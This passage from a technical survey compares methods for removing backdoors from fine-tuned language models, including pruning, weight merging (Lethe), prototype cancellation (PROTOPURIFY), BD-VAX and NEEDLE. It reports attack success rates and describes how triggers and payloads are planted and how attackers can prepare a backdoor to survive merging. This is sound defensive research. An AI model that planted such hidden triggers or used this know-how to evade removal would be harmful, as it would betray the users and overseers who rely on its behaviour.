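A defender can edit a model's weights directly, rather than letting training determine which weights change. The defender can delete some weights, average the weights with those of a clean model, or cancel a particular pattern of changes. Some of these methods assume that the defender can identify which parts of the weights contain the backdoor. Others assume that the defender can weaken the backdoor throughout the weights until the payload stops, while preserving the model's ordinary abilities.

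### Pruning, mixing and distillation

Pruning, the oldest of these approaches, deletes parts of the model. A neuron that responds only to "velquist" is inactive on clean prompts, which protects it from clean fine-tuning but also makes it easier to find. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) therefore deletes the neurons that are least active on clean data, then fine-tunes the model on clean examples to repair the damage. This works only if the backdoor's neurons are used for little else. A neuron that responds to both "velquist" and ordinary French text would be active on clean data, so it would not be deleted. Pruning might also delete neurons that store rarely used knowledge.

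*Fine-mixing* (2022) averages the backdoored weights with those of the clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. A third approach is distillation from a clean teacher model. In Neural Attention Distillation (2021), the defender trains the suspect model to match the teacher's internal attention patterns on clean data. W2SDefense (2024) uses a smaller teacher, which takes less compute to train. Distillation uses only clean prompts, so it doesn't directly correct the suspect model's response to "velquist". Like clean fine-tuning, it relies on the backdoor weakening as a side effect of training on clean data.

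### A worked example of dilution

Mixing can stop a payload without anyone locating the backdoor. Suppose the defender gives the backdoored weights a share $a$ and the clean weights the rest:

$$\theta(a) = a\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}.$$

On a harmful request containing "velquist", let the margin be the model's score for complying minus its score for refusing. The model complies when the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is 4 in the backdoored model and −2 in the clean one. If it changes in proportion to the mixture, it is

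$$m(a) = 4a - 2(1-a) = -2 + 6a.$$

The margin is 4 at $a = 1$ and 1 at $a = 0.5$, so an equal mixture of the two models would still comply. At $a = 0.3$ the margin is −0.2, and the model refuses. The payload stops once the backdoored model's share falls below one third, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the margin and so can't tell that an equal mixture is insufficient.

An ordinary ability survives the mixing if both models have it. If the margin for the right answer to a question is 3 in the suspect model and 1 in the clean one, the mixture's margin is 1.6 at $a = 0.3$. If the clean model has never learned the task and its margin is −2, the mixture's margin is −0.5 and the ability is lost. The clean model should therefore be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

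The example assumes that behaviour changes linearly with the weights, and some evidence supports this. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which adding, scaling or negating the weight changes from fine-tuning had roughly the expected effects on behaviour. It also cites evidence that averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned copies of one model often works well.

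But a language model multiplies signals through many layers, so the margin need not be linear in $a$. If a backdoor depends on two changed weights in succession, mixing weakens both changes, and the margin might be $-2 + 6a^2$. An equal mixture would then stop the payload, with a margin of −0.5. But if half of the backdoor's signal already produces its full effect in a later layer, the margin stays at 4 until $a$ falls below 0.5, and the defender needs more dilution than the linear formula suggests. Mixing two models with very different weights may also produce a model that performs poorly on every task.

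### Merging in a model trained on clean data

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun et al., USENIX Security 2026) develops dilution for a user who outsources fine-tuning. The user sends a pretrained model and a dataset to a company, which secretly adds a backdoor before returning the fine-tuned model. The user still has the original model and data, but can't afford to repeat the full training.

In Lethe, the user first fine-tunes the original pretrained model with LoRA on about 10% of the clean data. The user then merges this small-scale clean model with the suspect one by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP):

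$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta_{\text{suspect}} + \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta_{\text{clean}},$$

where $t$ is the clean model's share and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. SLERP follows an arc between the vectors instead of a straight line. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, so the angle is normally small and the result is close to the ordinary weighted average in the worked example.

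Lethe also changes the prompt. It picks out keywords in the user's text and adds their definitions from the WordNet dictionary. The definitions are meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. This step has to run on every prompt because it doesn't change the weights.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on Emotion, a dataset of short messages labeled by emotion. The CBA attack uses a trigger made of several words in different parts of the prompt. BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT plant the backdoor by editing weights, and LWP poisons the early layers.

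| Attack | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, fine-pruning | ASR, distillation | ASR, Lethe | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Accuracy, Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100% | 100% | 14.0% | 17.1% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| BadEdit | 100% | 8.7% | 38.1% | 37.9% | 5.2% | 94.4% | 84.3% |
| ROME | 99.0% | 5.2% | 15.1% | 41.3% | 3.6% | 91.6% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 3.8% | 26.2% | 47.5% | 4.2% | 93.9% | 82.4% |
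| LWP | 76.1% | 0.3% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 92.7% |

Lethe left an attack success rate below 7% in every classification test on the three models in the main results. Its clearest advantage was against CBA, which ordinary fine-tuning did not weaken at all. Against the other four attacks, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as Lethe and left the model more accurate than Lethe did, by 8.2 to 11.5 points for the three editing attacks. Fine-tuning was also much slower, taking 227 minutes on the CBA model compared with 34 for Lethe. Pruning and distillation left a substantial backdoor in most cases.

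When the models wrote free text, the hardest attack was DTBA, which splits a trigger scenario across several turns of a conversation. Lethe reduced its attack success rate from 65% to 9.5% in GPT2-XL, from 38% to 8% in Llama-2 and from 75% to 16% in DeepSeek-R1 7B. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy almost always fell by less than 3%. However, one DeepSeek model, whose backdoor had worked on only 5% of triggered prompts before Lethe, dropped from 93% to 79% on clean conversations.

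The merge accounts for most of the effect. In the preprint *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the merge and the dictionary definitions separately. For CBA in Llama-2 on Emotion, merging alone reduced the ASR from 100% to 12.9%. Definitions alone reduced it only to 98.2%, but adding them to the merge brought it down to 3.1%. Random tokens in place of definitions left the ASR at 100%.

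The merging method also affected the ASR. For DTBA in Llama-2, the ASR was 36.5% after merging with TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes and resolves conflicts between their signs. It was 2.5% when whole layers were taken from one model or the other. SLERP gave 17.0% in this comparison, but 8.0% in the main results for the same model and attack.

An attacker who expects a merge can prepare for it by training a clean model and subtracting its weight changes from the backdoored model. Against this prepared attack, Lethe left an ASR of 8.6% to 15.3% in five models, compared with 3.1% for the unprepared attack in Llama-2. In one of the five, the ASR fell from 70.7% to 8.59%. The paper gives the starting rate as 99.70%, but that was the rate for the original attack, before the preparation weakened it.

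### A backdoor spread over many layers

Pruning requires the defender to find the parts of the model that carry the backdoor. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tested how concentrated those parts are. They had poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat themselves, so they could undo the weight changes from poisoning in some parts of the model and keep them in others.

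Li and Kim eliminated the backdoor by undoing every change to the MLP weights, but it still worked after they undid every change to the attention weights. Undoing the MLP changes in only some of the 32 layers had no decisive effect until it covered about twelve consecutive layers. When they also undid the attention changes, four to six layers were enough. The backdoor survived when they shuffled the MLP changes among the layers. They conclude that many MLP layers redundantly store the link between trigger and payload, and that attention amplifies the signal from the trigger.

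This redundancy could arise because similar changes in different layers can push the hidden state in the same direction, so their effects add up. Suppose that 20 layers each raise the payload's margin by 0.3, from −2 to 4, and that the backdoor works when the margin is positive. Any seven of these layers are enough to keep it working, with a margin of 0.1, so a defender who prunes individual layers has to disable at least 14 of the 20. Diluting all the changes to 30% of their strength lowers the margin to −0.2, which disables the backdoor without the defender having to find any of the changes.

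Li and Kim go further and say that activation in any single layer can carry the backdoor through to the output. That is hard to reconcile with their result that undoing the changes to 12 of the 32 layers eliminates the backdoor, since 20 changed layers would remain. They report these experiments only as "persists" or "eliminated", without an attack success rate, so a weakened backdoor may be listed as either.

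A difference in method may explain why their finding seems to contradict the experiments by Yu and colleagues, in which ablating about 3% of the attention heads could suppress a payload. Ablating a head removes everything it does, while Li and Kim removed only what the poisoned training had changed. A backdoor could depend on heads that already carried information about unusual words before the poisoning. Disabling these heads would then stop the payload, even though undoing the changes to attention wouldn't.

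If many layers hold copies of the link, deleting a few suspicious neurons in one place is unlikely to work, and the defender has to find the relevant neurons throughout the model. In two recent methods, the defender tries to find them by inserting new backdoors and recording which weights change.

### Cancelling a backdoor prototype

PROTOPURIFY, the method in *Plato's Form*, comes largely from the team behind Lethe. Chen and colleagues designed it for a company that repairs many customers' models without knowing what the customers use them for. The company builds one library of simulated backdoors for each base model and reuses it.

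The company makes each entry by fine-tuning two copies of the clean base model with identical settings, one on an ordinary dataset and the other on the same dataset plus poisoned examples. Subtracting the first copy's weights from the second's gives a backdoor vector, $v = \theta_{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever both copies learned about the task. Averaging the vectors from one dataset gives a prototype.

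To check a suspect model, the company subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and picks the prototype whose direction is most similar to the difference. It then compares the difference with that prototype layer by layer. The similarity is usually low in the early layers and then rises sharply, at layer 4 in a test on Emotion and at layer 6 in a test on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. The company doesn't change the layers before this rise, to protect basic language ability.

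In the remaining layers, the company splits each matrix of weight changes into simple components by singular value decomposition:

$$W' - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i b_i^{\top},$$

where each $a_i b_i^{\top}$ is a pattern of changes and $\lambda_i$ is its strength. A component's backdoor score is the size of its overlap with the same matrix in the prototype. The company multiplies the strength of every high-scoring component by $1 - \alpha$ and adds all the components back to the base weights.

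For example, suppose the components have strengths 4, 2 and 1 and backdoor scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean score, or about 0.76, only the second component's score exceeds it. With $\alpha = 0.9$, that component's strength falls from 2 to 0.2. The strongest component keeps its full strength because it barely resembles the prototype.

Chen and colleagues tested PROTOPURIFY on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with four attacks and five classification datasets. The attack success rate (ASR) after purification averaged 10.1% in Llama and 14.3% in Mistral. In 24 of the 40 results, the ASR was above the abstract's figure of "below 10%", and the highest was 33.1%. Accuracy fell by about nine points in two of the Llama models backdoored with VPI, an attack whose trigger can be a topic, although the loss is below 3% according to the abstract.

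In the same tests, Lethe left CBA with an ASR of 57.8% on SST-2 in Llama-3-8B, far higher than in the Lethe paper's tests on other models. The later paper assumes that the defender has no data from the model's own task, so Lethe may have lacked the suitable clean model that dilution requires.

Subtracting the clean copy is essential to the method. When Chen and colleagues built prototypes from the poisoned copies' changes alone, the ASR on SST-2 stayed between 46% and 74%. On Emotion, accuracy fell to between 0% and 24%, because the prototypes also contained what the model had learned about the task. However, two of their tables report different accuracies for the standard method. For the Emotion model with the VPI backdoor, both give an ASR of 11.7%, but one gives an accuracy of 86.1% and the other 46.1%.

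Varying the strength setting $\alpha$ partially tests the assumption of linearity. As $\alpha$ rose, the ASR fell, while accuracy stayed fairly high up to about $\alpha = 1$ and then quickly dropped to zero. This sudden drop is consistent with linearity, since a margin that changes steadily can still flip many answers within a narrow range, but it leaves a defender little room for error above $\alpha = 1$.

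PROTOPURIFY's scores partly support Li and Kim's finding about MLPs. Compared with a clean model, models with the CBA backdoor had average scores 0.107 higher in the MLP weights but only 0.004 higher in the attention weights. For BadEdit, the increases were 1.65 in the MLP weights and 1.59 in the attention weights, so the concentration in MLPs doesn't hold for every attack.

### Building backdoors on the suspect model itself

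In Li and Kim's own method, BD-VAX, the defender plants several known backdoors in copies of the suspect model and looks for what these backdoors have in common. Unlike the methods that plant a known backdoor and remove it by retraining, BD-VAX uses the copies only to find suspicious neurons, and then repairs the original model.

By default the defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, one copy trains on ordinary instructions and the other on the same instructions plus poisoned ones. Each pair uses a different trigger and payload. In Li and Kim's examples, "PurpleWolf" produces "You are garbage!" and "RedGhost" produces "You are trash!". The difference between the two copies in pair $i$ is $\Delta_i$. Any backdoor already in the suspect model should largely cancel out, since both copies start with it.

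The defender then scores each MLP neuron $j$ by how much its weights differ within the pairs and how consistent the direction of the difference is:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Delta_{i,j} \rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k} \max\{0, \cos(\Delta_{i,j}, \Delta_{k,j})\}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The defender resets the highest-scoring neurons in each layer (3% in the 7B model and 8% in the 13B model) to random starting values. If the suspect model came as a LoRA adapter, the defender instead sets 35% or 40% of the adapter's MLP changes to zero. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples for five epochs at an ordinary learning rate.

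Li and Kim tested two payloads, an insult and a needless refusal, on the two sizes of Llama-2-Chat. The table gives the average ASR over five attacks, recalculated from the individual results because a few of the printed averages are wrong.

| Model and payload | Before | Fine-tuning, all weights | Fine-pruning, all weights | BD-VAX, all weights | Fine-pruning, LoRA | BD-VAX, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
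| 7B, insult | 28.2% | 29.2% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| 13B, insult | 52.4% | 52.2% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| 7B, refusal | 82.0% | 82.7% | 45.6% | 6.7% | 65.4% | 10.8% |
| 13B, refusal | 87.7% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 26.5% | 82.8% | 12.9% |

Fine-tuning all the weights on the same 200 examples had no effect, so the clean examples alone don't explain BD-VAX's effect there. The LoRA fine-pruning column serves as a control because Li and Kim chose its neurons at random. In the 7B refusal models, ASR was 65% after random selection and 11% after BD-VAX, which suggests choosing the right neurons matters a great deal. The insult results are less informative because two of the five attacks worked on less than 7% of triggered prompts before any repair.

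The refusal backdoor in the 13B model was the hardest to remove when BD-VAX was applied to the full set of weights. The remaining ASR ranged from 19% to 32% across the five attacks. Li and Kim also let the method suppress attention heads in Mistral-7B, so the focus on MLPs doesn't carry over unchanged to a different model.

The utility tests mainly used models with one of the insult backdoors. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the clean 7B model scored 23.0%, the backdoored one 13.6% and the repaired one 17.6% (20.9% in the LoRA setting). The repair raised the MT-Bench score from 3.52 to 5.68, compared with 6.27 for the clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 5.76, so much of the recovery probably comes from the clean examples.

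The shared signature matters less to the method than its name suggests. In a test on a 7B refusal model, ranking neurons only by the size of their changes left an ASR of 10.3%, almost the same as the 10.7% for the full score. Ranking only by consistency across pairs left 77.0%. Consistency seems mainly to protect utility, but the effect is small, with average accuracy of 59.4% for the full score and 58.9% for size alone. Using several pairs did help, since one pair left an ASR of 40.9%, but using more than five brought little further improvement.

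Anyone reproducing BD-VAX should follow the paper's settings rather than those on Li and Kim's project page. The version on the page multiplies size and consistency instead of adding them, which would give consistency much more influence, and uses seven pairs by default.

### Whether a clean reference model is necessary

All three methods are meant for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but they have different requirements. Lethe needs a trusted pretrained model because its clean model starts from it. This is reasonable when the user supplied the pretrained model. But someone who downloads a finished model may not know its origin, and a backdoor from pretraining would be in both of the models that Lethe merges.

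Lethe can work without the original clean data. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,600 training examples from five samples, and merging in a model trained on them reduced the attack success rate of CBA on Emotion from 100% to 6.7%. Accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 92.9% with real data. The pretrained model was still clean in this test, so the result doesn't show that Lethe works without a clean pretrained model.

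PROTOPURIFY also requires a clean base model, although *Plato's Form* describes the method's assumptions as minimal. The defender trains the simulated backdoors from the base model, subtracts the base weights from the suspect model's weights, and rebuilds the repaired model on top of the base weights. If the base model already contained the backdoor, the subtraction would remove it from the calculation, and rebuilding on the base weights would put it back into the repaired model.

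Of the three, only BD-VAX can work without a clean reference model, because both copies in every pair come from the suspect model. This is fully true only when the defender repairs the full set of weights. In the LoRA setting, the defender knows that the attacker's changes are in the adapter, and setting parts of it to zero moves the model back towards the underlying model, which helps only if the underlying model is clean.

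### How closely the simulations match the tests

A method that learns from simulated backdoors may work only on backdoors similar to those it has seen. Lethe avoids this problem because it doesn't simulate any. Some of the backdoors used to test BD-VAX closely resemble its simulated ones. One tested backdoor uses "BadMagic" to produce "You are stupid!", and the simulated ones pair names such as "PurpleWolf" with insults that differ from that one by a word. The refusal payload is less like the simulated examples, and BD-VAX did worse on it. However, refusal backdoors were also stronger to begin with, so the difference in payload may not be the reason. All the triggers were fixed words or phrases, so triggers based on style or sentence patterns remain untested.

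Chen and colleagues were more careful about overlap between datasets. When they tested PROTOPURIFY on a classification dataset, they excluded every prototype built from it. But they say the simulated backdoors come from the same families of attack as the tests. One simulated trigger, for example, puts a word in the instruction and another in the input, as CBA does. The method worked better when the simulations resembled the real backdoor more closely. Knowledge of the likely attack improved the results, and including simulations from the suspect model's own task lowered the ASR by a further 8.0 points on Emotion and 3.4 on SST-2.

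The text-generation tests are more convincing. Chen and colleagues applied prototypes from classification tasks to conversational models, including models with two attacks absent from the classification tests. For DTBA, the ASR fell from 59.5% to 8.5% in Llama and from 77.0% to 6.0% in Mistral. For AutoPoison, which hides the attacker's instructions in the training data, it fell from about 80% to 6.5% in Llama and 8.0% in Mistral. Compared with the backdoored models, scores on clean conversations fell by at most five points, and some rose. A prototype can therefore transfer to a different kind of task and payload, at least between attacks that fine-tune the same base model.

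## Head-to-head comparisons of removal methods

Most results so far come from each method's developers, who chose the models, triggers and settings. When other researchers ran BEEAR, CROW and BD-VAX, the backdoors often survived. Some of these failures are probably due to limits of the methods, and others to the settings those researchers used.

### BackdoorLLM

Removal methods are easier to compare when they are tested on the same models, attacked in the same way. *BackdoorLLM*, which Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, provides poisoned datasets, training code and scoring rules for this purpose. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists it among the first benchmarks for backdoors in language models.

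The benchmark covers eight attacks and six models. Five of the attacks poison the fine-tuning data, and BadEdit rewrites weights. The other two don't change the weights, so repairing the weights can't stop them. BadChain puts misleading worked examples in the prompt, and TA² adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs.

Li and colleagues also tested seven defences and concluded that they were largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that get past refusals. One difficulty is that poisoning can weaken refusals even when the trigger is absent. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 21% of harmful requests before any poisoning. Averaged over the five data-poisoning attacks, the poisoned models complied with 84% when the trigger was present and 34% when it was absent, so a defence that completely removed the trigger's effect would still leave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 34%.

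### BEEAR and CROW on harmful compliance

Iwahana and colleagues used the BackdoorLLM code to compare their planted-backdoor method with several others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, with the helpfulness grade out of ten in brackets. "Pruning" means setting the smallest half of the LoRA weights to zero, and "4-bit" means rounding every weight to one of 16 levels.

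| Trigger | No repair | BEEAR | CROW | Pruning | 4-bit | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 (5.30) | 8.08 (1.59) | 75.76 (5.16) | 74.75 (5.49) | 82.83 (5.12) | 1.01 (5.44) |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 (5.21) | 58.59 (4.74) | 90.91 (5.31) | 91.92 (5.03) | 87.88 (4.91) | 7.07 (5.42) |
| Sentence pattern | 77.78 (5.04) | 16.16 (4.56) | 76.77 (4.89) | 70.71 (5.31) | 68.69 (4.84) | 2.02 (5.19) |

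BEEAR, which trains the model to behave well despite a learned perturbation, greatly weakened two of the three backdoors, but the random-string model's helpfulness grade fell from 5.30 to 1.59. Garbled answers count as compliance in this test, so that model's ASR of 8% means that 92% of its triggered answers contained a refusal phrase. The repaired model may have been refusing nearly everything, which would explain both the low ASR and the low helpfulness grade.

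A defender who followed Zeng and colleagues' rule of stopping when the helpfulness score settles would have noticed the collapse and tried gentler settings. But those might have left more of the backdoor in place, and the defender couldn't have measured that without the trigger.

CROW, which trains consecutive layers to produce similar hidden states, did almost nothing. One possible reason is the payload, since CROW's developers mainly tested backdoors that produced insults, needless refusals or unwanted code. The learning rate may also have been too low, since Iwahana and colleagues used 0.0001, whereas Kim and colleagues give CROW's recommended rate as 0.001. Helpfulness also changed little, which suggests that the repair barely altered the model.

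Iwahana and colleagues didn't tune the settings of any method, including their own. This is unfair to methods that are sensitive to their settings, but it is fairly realistic, because someone who has downloaded a suspect model and doesn't know the trigger can't try ten learning rates and keep the one with the lowest ASR.

### Six backdoors in two small models

Kim and colleagues ran CROW at the recommended learning rate. They planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, using three payloads: the insult "You are stupid!", a needless refusal, and a line of code containing a secret key. They paired each payload with two triggers, "BadMagic" and a sentence giving the current year. The backdoors worked on 97.5% to 100% of triggered prompts.

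The table gives the ASR after each repair, in percent, with Gemma first and Qwen second. OSFT inserts the real trigger into ordinary prompts and trains on normal answers. NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' own method, also uses the real trigger. The last row gives the average relative loss on ability benchmarks, so a negative number is a gain.

| Payload and trigger | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | BD-VAX | OSFT | NEEDLE |
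|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 22.5 / 3.5 | 1.5 / 10.5 | 15.0 / 2.0 | 0 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| Insult, year | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 1.0 |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 100 / 92.0 | 24.5 / 92.5 | 96.5 / 54.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 11.5 |
| Refusal, year | 100 / 99.5 | 1.5 / 93.5 | 71.5 / 3.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 6.5 / 15.5 |
| Code, "BadMagic" | 98.0 / 98.5 | 2.5 / 95.5 | 29.5 / 74.0 | 84.0 / 85.5 | 0 / 0 |
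| Code, year | 95.0 / 99.0 | 0 / 87.0 | 12.5 / 33.0 | 91.5 / 90.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Mean ASR | 69.25 / 65.42 | 5.00 / 63.25 | 37.58 / 27.75 | 29.42 / 29.58 | 1.67 / 5.00 |
| Ability lost | −0.77 / −2.00 | 14.80 / 4.49 | −1.64 / −3.89 | −0.70 / −1.90 | 0.48 / 0.72 |

Clean fine-tuning on 100 examples nearly eliminated the insults but left the other payloads almost untouched, so no backdoor had an ASR near the method's mean of 65% or 69%. The insult is evidently the easiest payload to remove, which matters because many developers have used it as their main test.

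CROW removed most of the backdoors from Gemma, but it also greatly reduced performance on some benchmarks. In the model with the "BadMagic" code backdoor, accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K fell from 75.6% to 49.3%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 73.0% to 39.7%. MMLU accuracy fell by only about four points, so a developer who reported only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

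CROW left the refusal and code backdoors in Qwen nearly intact. Kim and colleagues set the strength of its consistency loss to 5.5 for the refusal backdoor, while CROW's developers used 11. The weaker setting may explain some of the refusal results, but it worked fairly well against the refusal backdoor in Gemma, so the results also depend on the model.

BD-VAX, which plants backdoors in copies of the suspect model to find suspicious neurons, was also inconsistent. It left the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor at 96.5% in Gemma, whereas BD-VAX's developers, Li and Kim, reported averages of 11% to 13% for refusal backdoors in LoRA-trained Llama models. Kim and colleagues trained their refusal backdoors on 3,000 examples that taught the model exactly when to refuse, including harmful requests that contained the trigger and were paired with an ordinary refusal. This may have produced a more robust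 backdoor than those BD-VAX had previously been tested on.

### Removing one direction with NEEDLE

Because the defender already knows the trigger, NEEDLE is a useful reference point for how much of a backdoor can be removed, and with what downsides.

The defender collects the model's answers to 100 prompts with the trigger and the same prompts without it. At each layer, let $\mu_t$ be the average hidden state over the tokens of the triggered answers and $\mu_o$ the average over the ordinary ones. Their difference is $\delta = \mu_t - \mu_o$. NEEDLE subtracts the part of $\delta$ that lies along $\mu_o$ and scales the rest to length 1:

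$$\tilde b = \delta - \frac{\mu_o^{\top}\delta}{\lVert\mu_o\rVert^2}\,\mu_o, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde b}{\lVert\tilde b\rVert}.$$

The result, $b$, is the backdoor direction. For the refusal payload, the defender instead runs the model on both prompts followed by the same ordinary answer, because comparing refusals with normal answers would mostly measure refusal.

Attention and the MLP each add to the hidden state through an output matrix $W$. Replacing $W$ with $W - bb^{\top}W$, where $b$ is a unit vector along the backdoor direction, stops them from adding anything in that direction. In Gemma, this edit cut the attack success rate of the "BadMagic" insult backdoor to 5.5%, but raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse.

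NEEDLE therefore protects a set of refusal directions. The defender compares hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused with those for requests it answered. The average difference gives one direction, and the main variations around that average give three more. Let the four columns of $R$ be these directions, made perpendicular and of length 1. NEEDLE then makes the edit using only the part of $b$ that lies outside them:

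$$u = b - RR^{\top}b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

The new matrix writes nothing along $b$ because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged because $R^{\top}u = 0$.

For example, suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, the only refusal direction is (1, 0), and the backdoor direction is $b$ = (0.6, 0.8). A layer that adds (2, 1) to the hidden state has a backdoor component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The simple edit subtracts 2$b$ and leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the refusal coordinate falls from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE subtracts a multiple of $u$ = (0, 0.8) and leaves (2, −1.5), which has a backdoor component of zero and keeps the refusal coordinate at 2.

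The protected edit is larger than the simple one, 2.5 units instead of 2 in this example, and it grows with the overlap. When the cosine similarity between $b$ and the refusal directions is 0.86, the protected edit is about twice as large as the simple one. Kim and colleagues report that similarity for the refusal backdoor in Qwen, the case where NEEDLE did worst.

The defender edits layers 12 to 34 in order and, after each edit, fits a small correction for any drift in the refusal directions caused by earlier edits. In the Gemma insult model, the full method limited the rise in harmful compliance to 5.8 points, compared with 11.6 points when the defender protected only one refusal direction. Editing every layer removed the backdoor completely but reduced the model's measured ability by about 4%.

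The success of these edits suggests that a simple backdoor depends heavily on one direction per layer. The backdoor can still involve several mechanisms; Antoun and colleagues found that separate features detect the trigger, carry its signal through the model and track the output language. NEEDLE estimates a new direction at every layer, so it can block the signal even if the direction's meaning changes between layers.

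How well removal worked depended on where in the text the defender measured the direction. In a version without refusal protection, Kim and colleagues measured it at the last token of the prompt, where researchers often measure the trigger-induced shift. Removing that direction from Gemma left the ASR at 100%, while removing the direction measured over the whole answer lowered it to 5.5%. A large shift at the end of the prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what a repair has to change.

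Unlike "velquist", none of the six backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. A backdoor that does so could be particularly hard for NEEDLE to remove. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger of this kind makes the hidden states of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones. If the trigger works mainly by suppressing the refusal directions, an edit that leaves those directions unchanged might leave much of the backdoor in place.

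### What knowing the trigger is worth

Comparing clean fine-tuning with OSFT is a better way to measure how much the trigger helped than looking at NEEDLE's low ASR. Kim and colleagues used the same 100 examples and training settings for clean fine-tuning and OSFT, and the only difference was that OSFT put the trigger in the prompts. NEEDLE differs from the other methods in many ways, so its low ASR doesn't by itself show the trigger's effect.

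For the refusal payload, clean fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 92% to 100%, while OSFT, which trains with the trigger, left 0.5% in all four models. Clean fine-tuning already worked on the insult payload, so using the trigger could add little.

OSFT used the trigger but still left an ASR of 84% to 91.5% on the code backdoor, probably because of its training prompts rather than because knowing the trigger isn't enough. The backdoor was active only when the prompt contained the trigger and also asked for code. OSFT trained on general instructions with the trigger inserted, and the backdoored model already answered non-coding requests normally, so most of the examples would have given OSFT little to correct. NEEDLE's defender, by contrast, used coding prompts to find the backdoor direction.

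Kim and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They compared each model before and after repair using KL divergence, which is zero when two models' next-token probabilities are identical. OSFT changed the code-backdoored models' answers to triggered coding prompts by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, about as much as it changed their answers to untriggered ones. NEEDLE changed the triggered answers by 0.75 to 0.85. OSFT with coding prompts might well have removed the backdoor, but they did not test this, so NEEDLE's largest advantage remains in doubt.

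On the other two payloads, OSFT left a lower average ASR than NEEDLE, at 0.25% versus 2.5% in Gemma and 0.5% versus 7.5% in Qwen. But NEEDLE disturbed the models less. The models with refusal backdoors gave harmful answers to between 1% and 7% of harmful requests before removal, between 19% and 23% after OSFT, and between 3% and 16% after NEEDLE.

A defender who knows the trigger can remove these backdoors easily and reliably if the training prompts also meet any other condition the backdoor depends on. No method that works without the trigger did as well on both models.

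### Recovering the trigger

A defender who could reconstruct the trigger could use NEEDLE or OSFT on a downloaded model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tried to reconstruct triggers in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026). Models memorise some of their training data, so the defender lets the suspect model generate text without a prompt, hoping it will reproduce some of the poisoned examples. A scanner then looks for strings that recur in this text and ranks them by how they affect the model's attention and output probabilities. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

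*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises the results of a scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. For a backdoor that produced insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. It is designed mainly for triggers that are fixed strings, and it is not guaranteed to find them.

Triggers without a fixed string are likely to be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test with a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise. The researchers generated 512 texts from the backdoored model, and only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor because its tone wasn't obsessive. The experiment tested only the sampling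 step, and a defender could generate far more texts. But the scanner looks for recurring strings, and obsessive messages need not share any.

A defender may not need to reconstruct the trigger exactly. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers. If that is common, a defender could search for any of many working triggers instead of a single one. However, strings that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned backdoor. When several words do activate a backdoor, training on only the one the defender found might leave the others working. Kim and colleagues measured NEEDLE's success only with the exact triggers they had used to plan the edit.

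Reconstructing the trigger and then removing the backdoor could therefore work well for fixed strings, which include "velquist" and most triggers in published experiments. An end-to-end test would have to start with a suspect model, pass whatever the scanner finds to the removal method, and count the cases where the scanner finds nothing or the wrong string. Kim and colleagues list such a test as future work.

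### How much weight the comparisons can bear

The table gives the range of final ASRs for each method, depending on who ran it. The developers' figures for BD-VAX are averages over five attacks, and the others are individual results.

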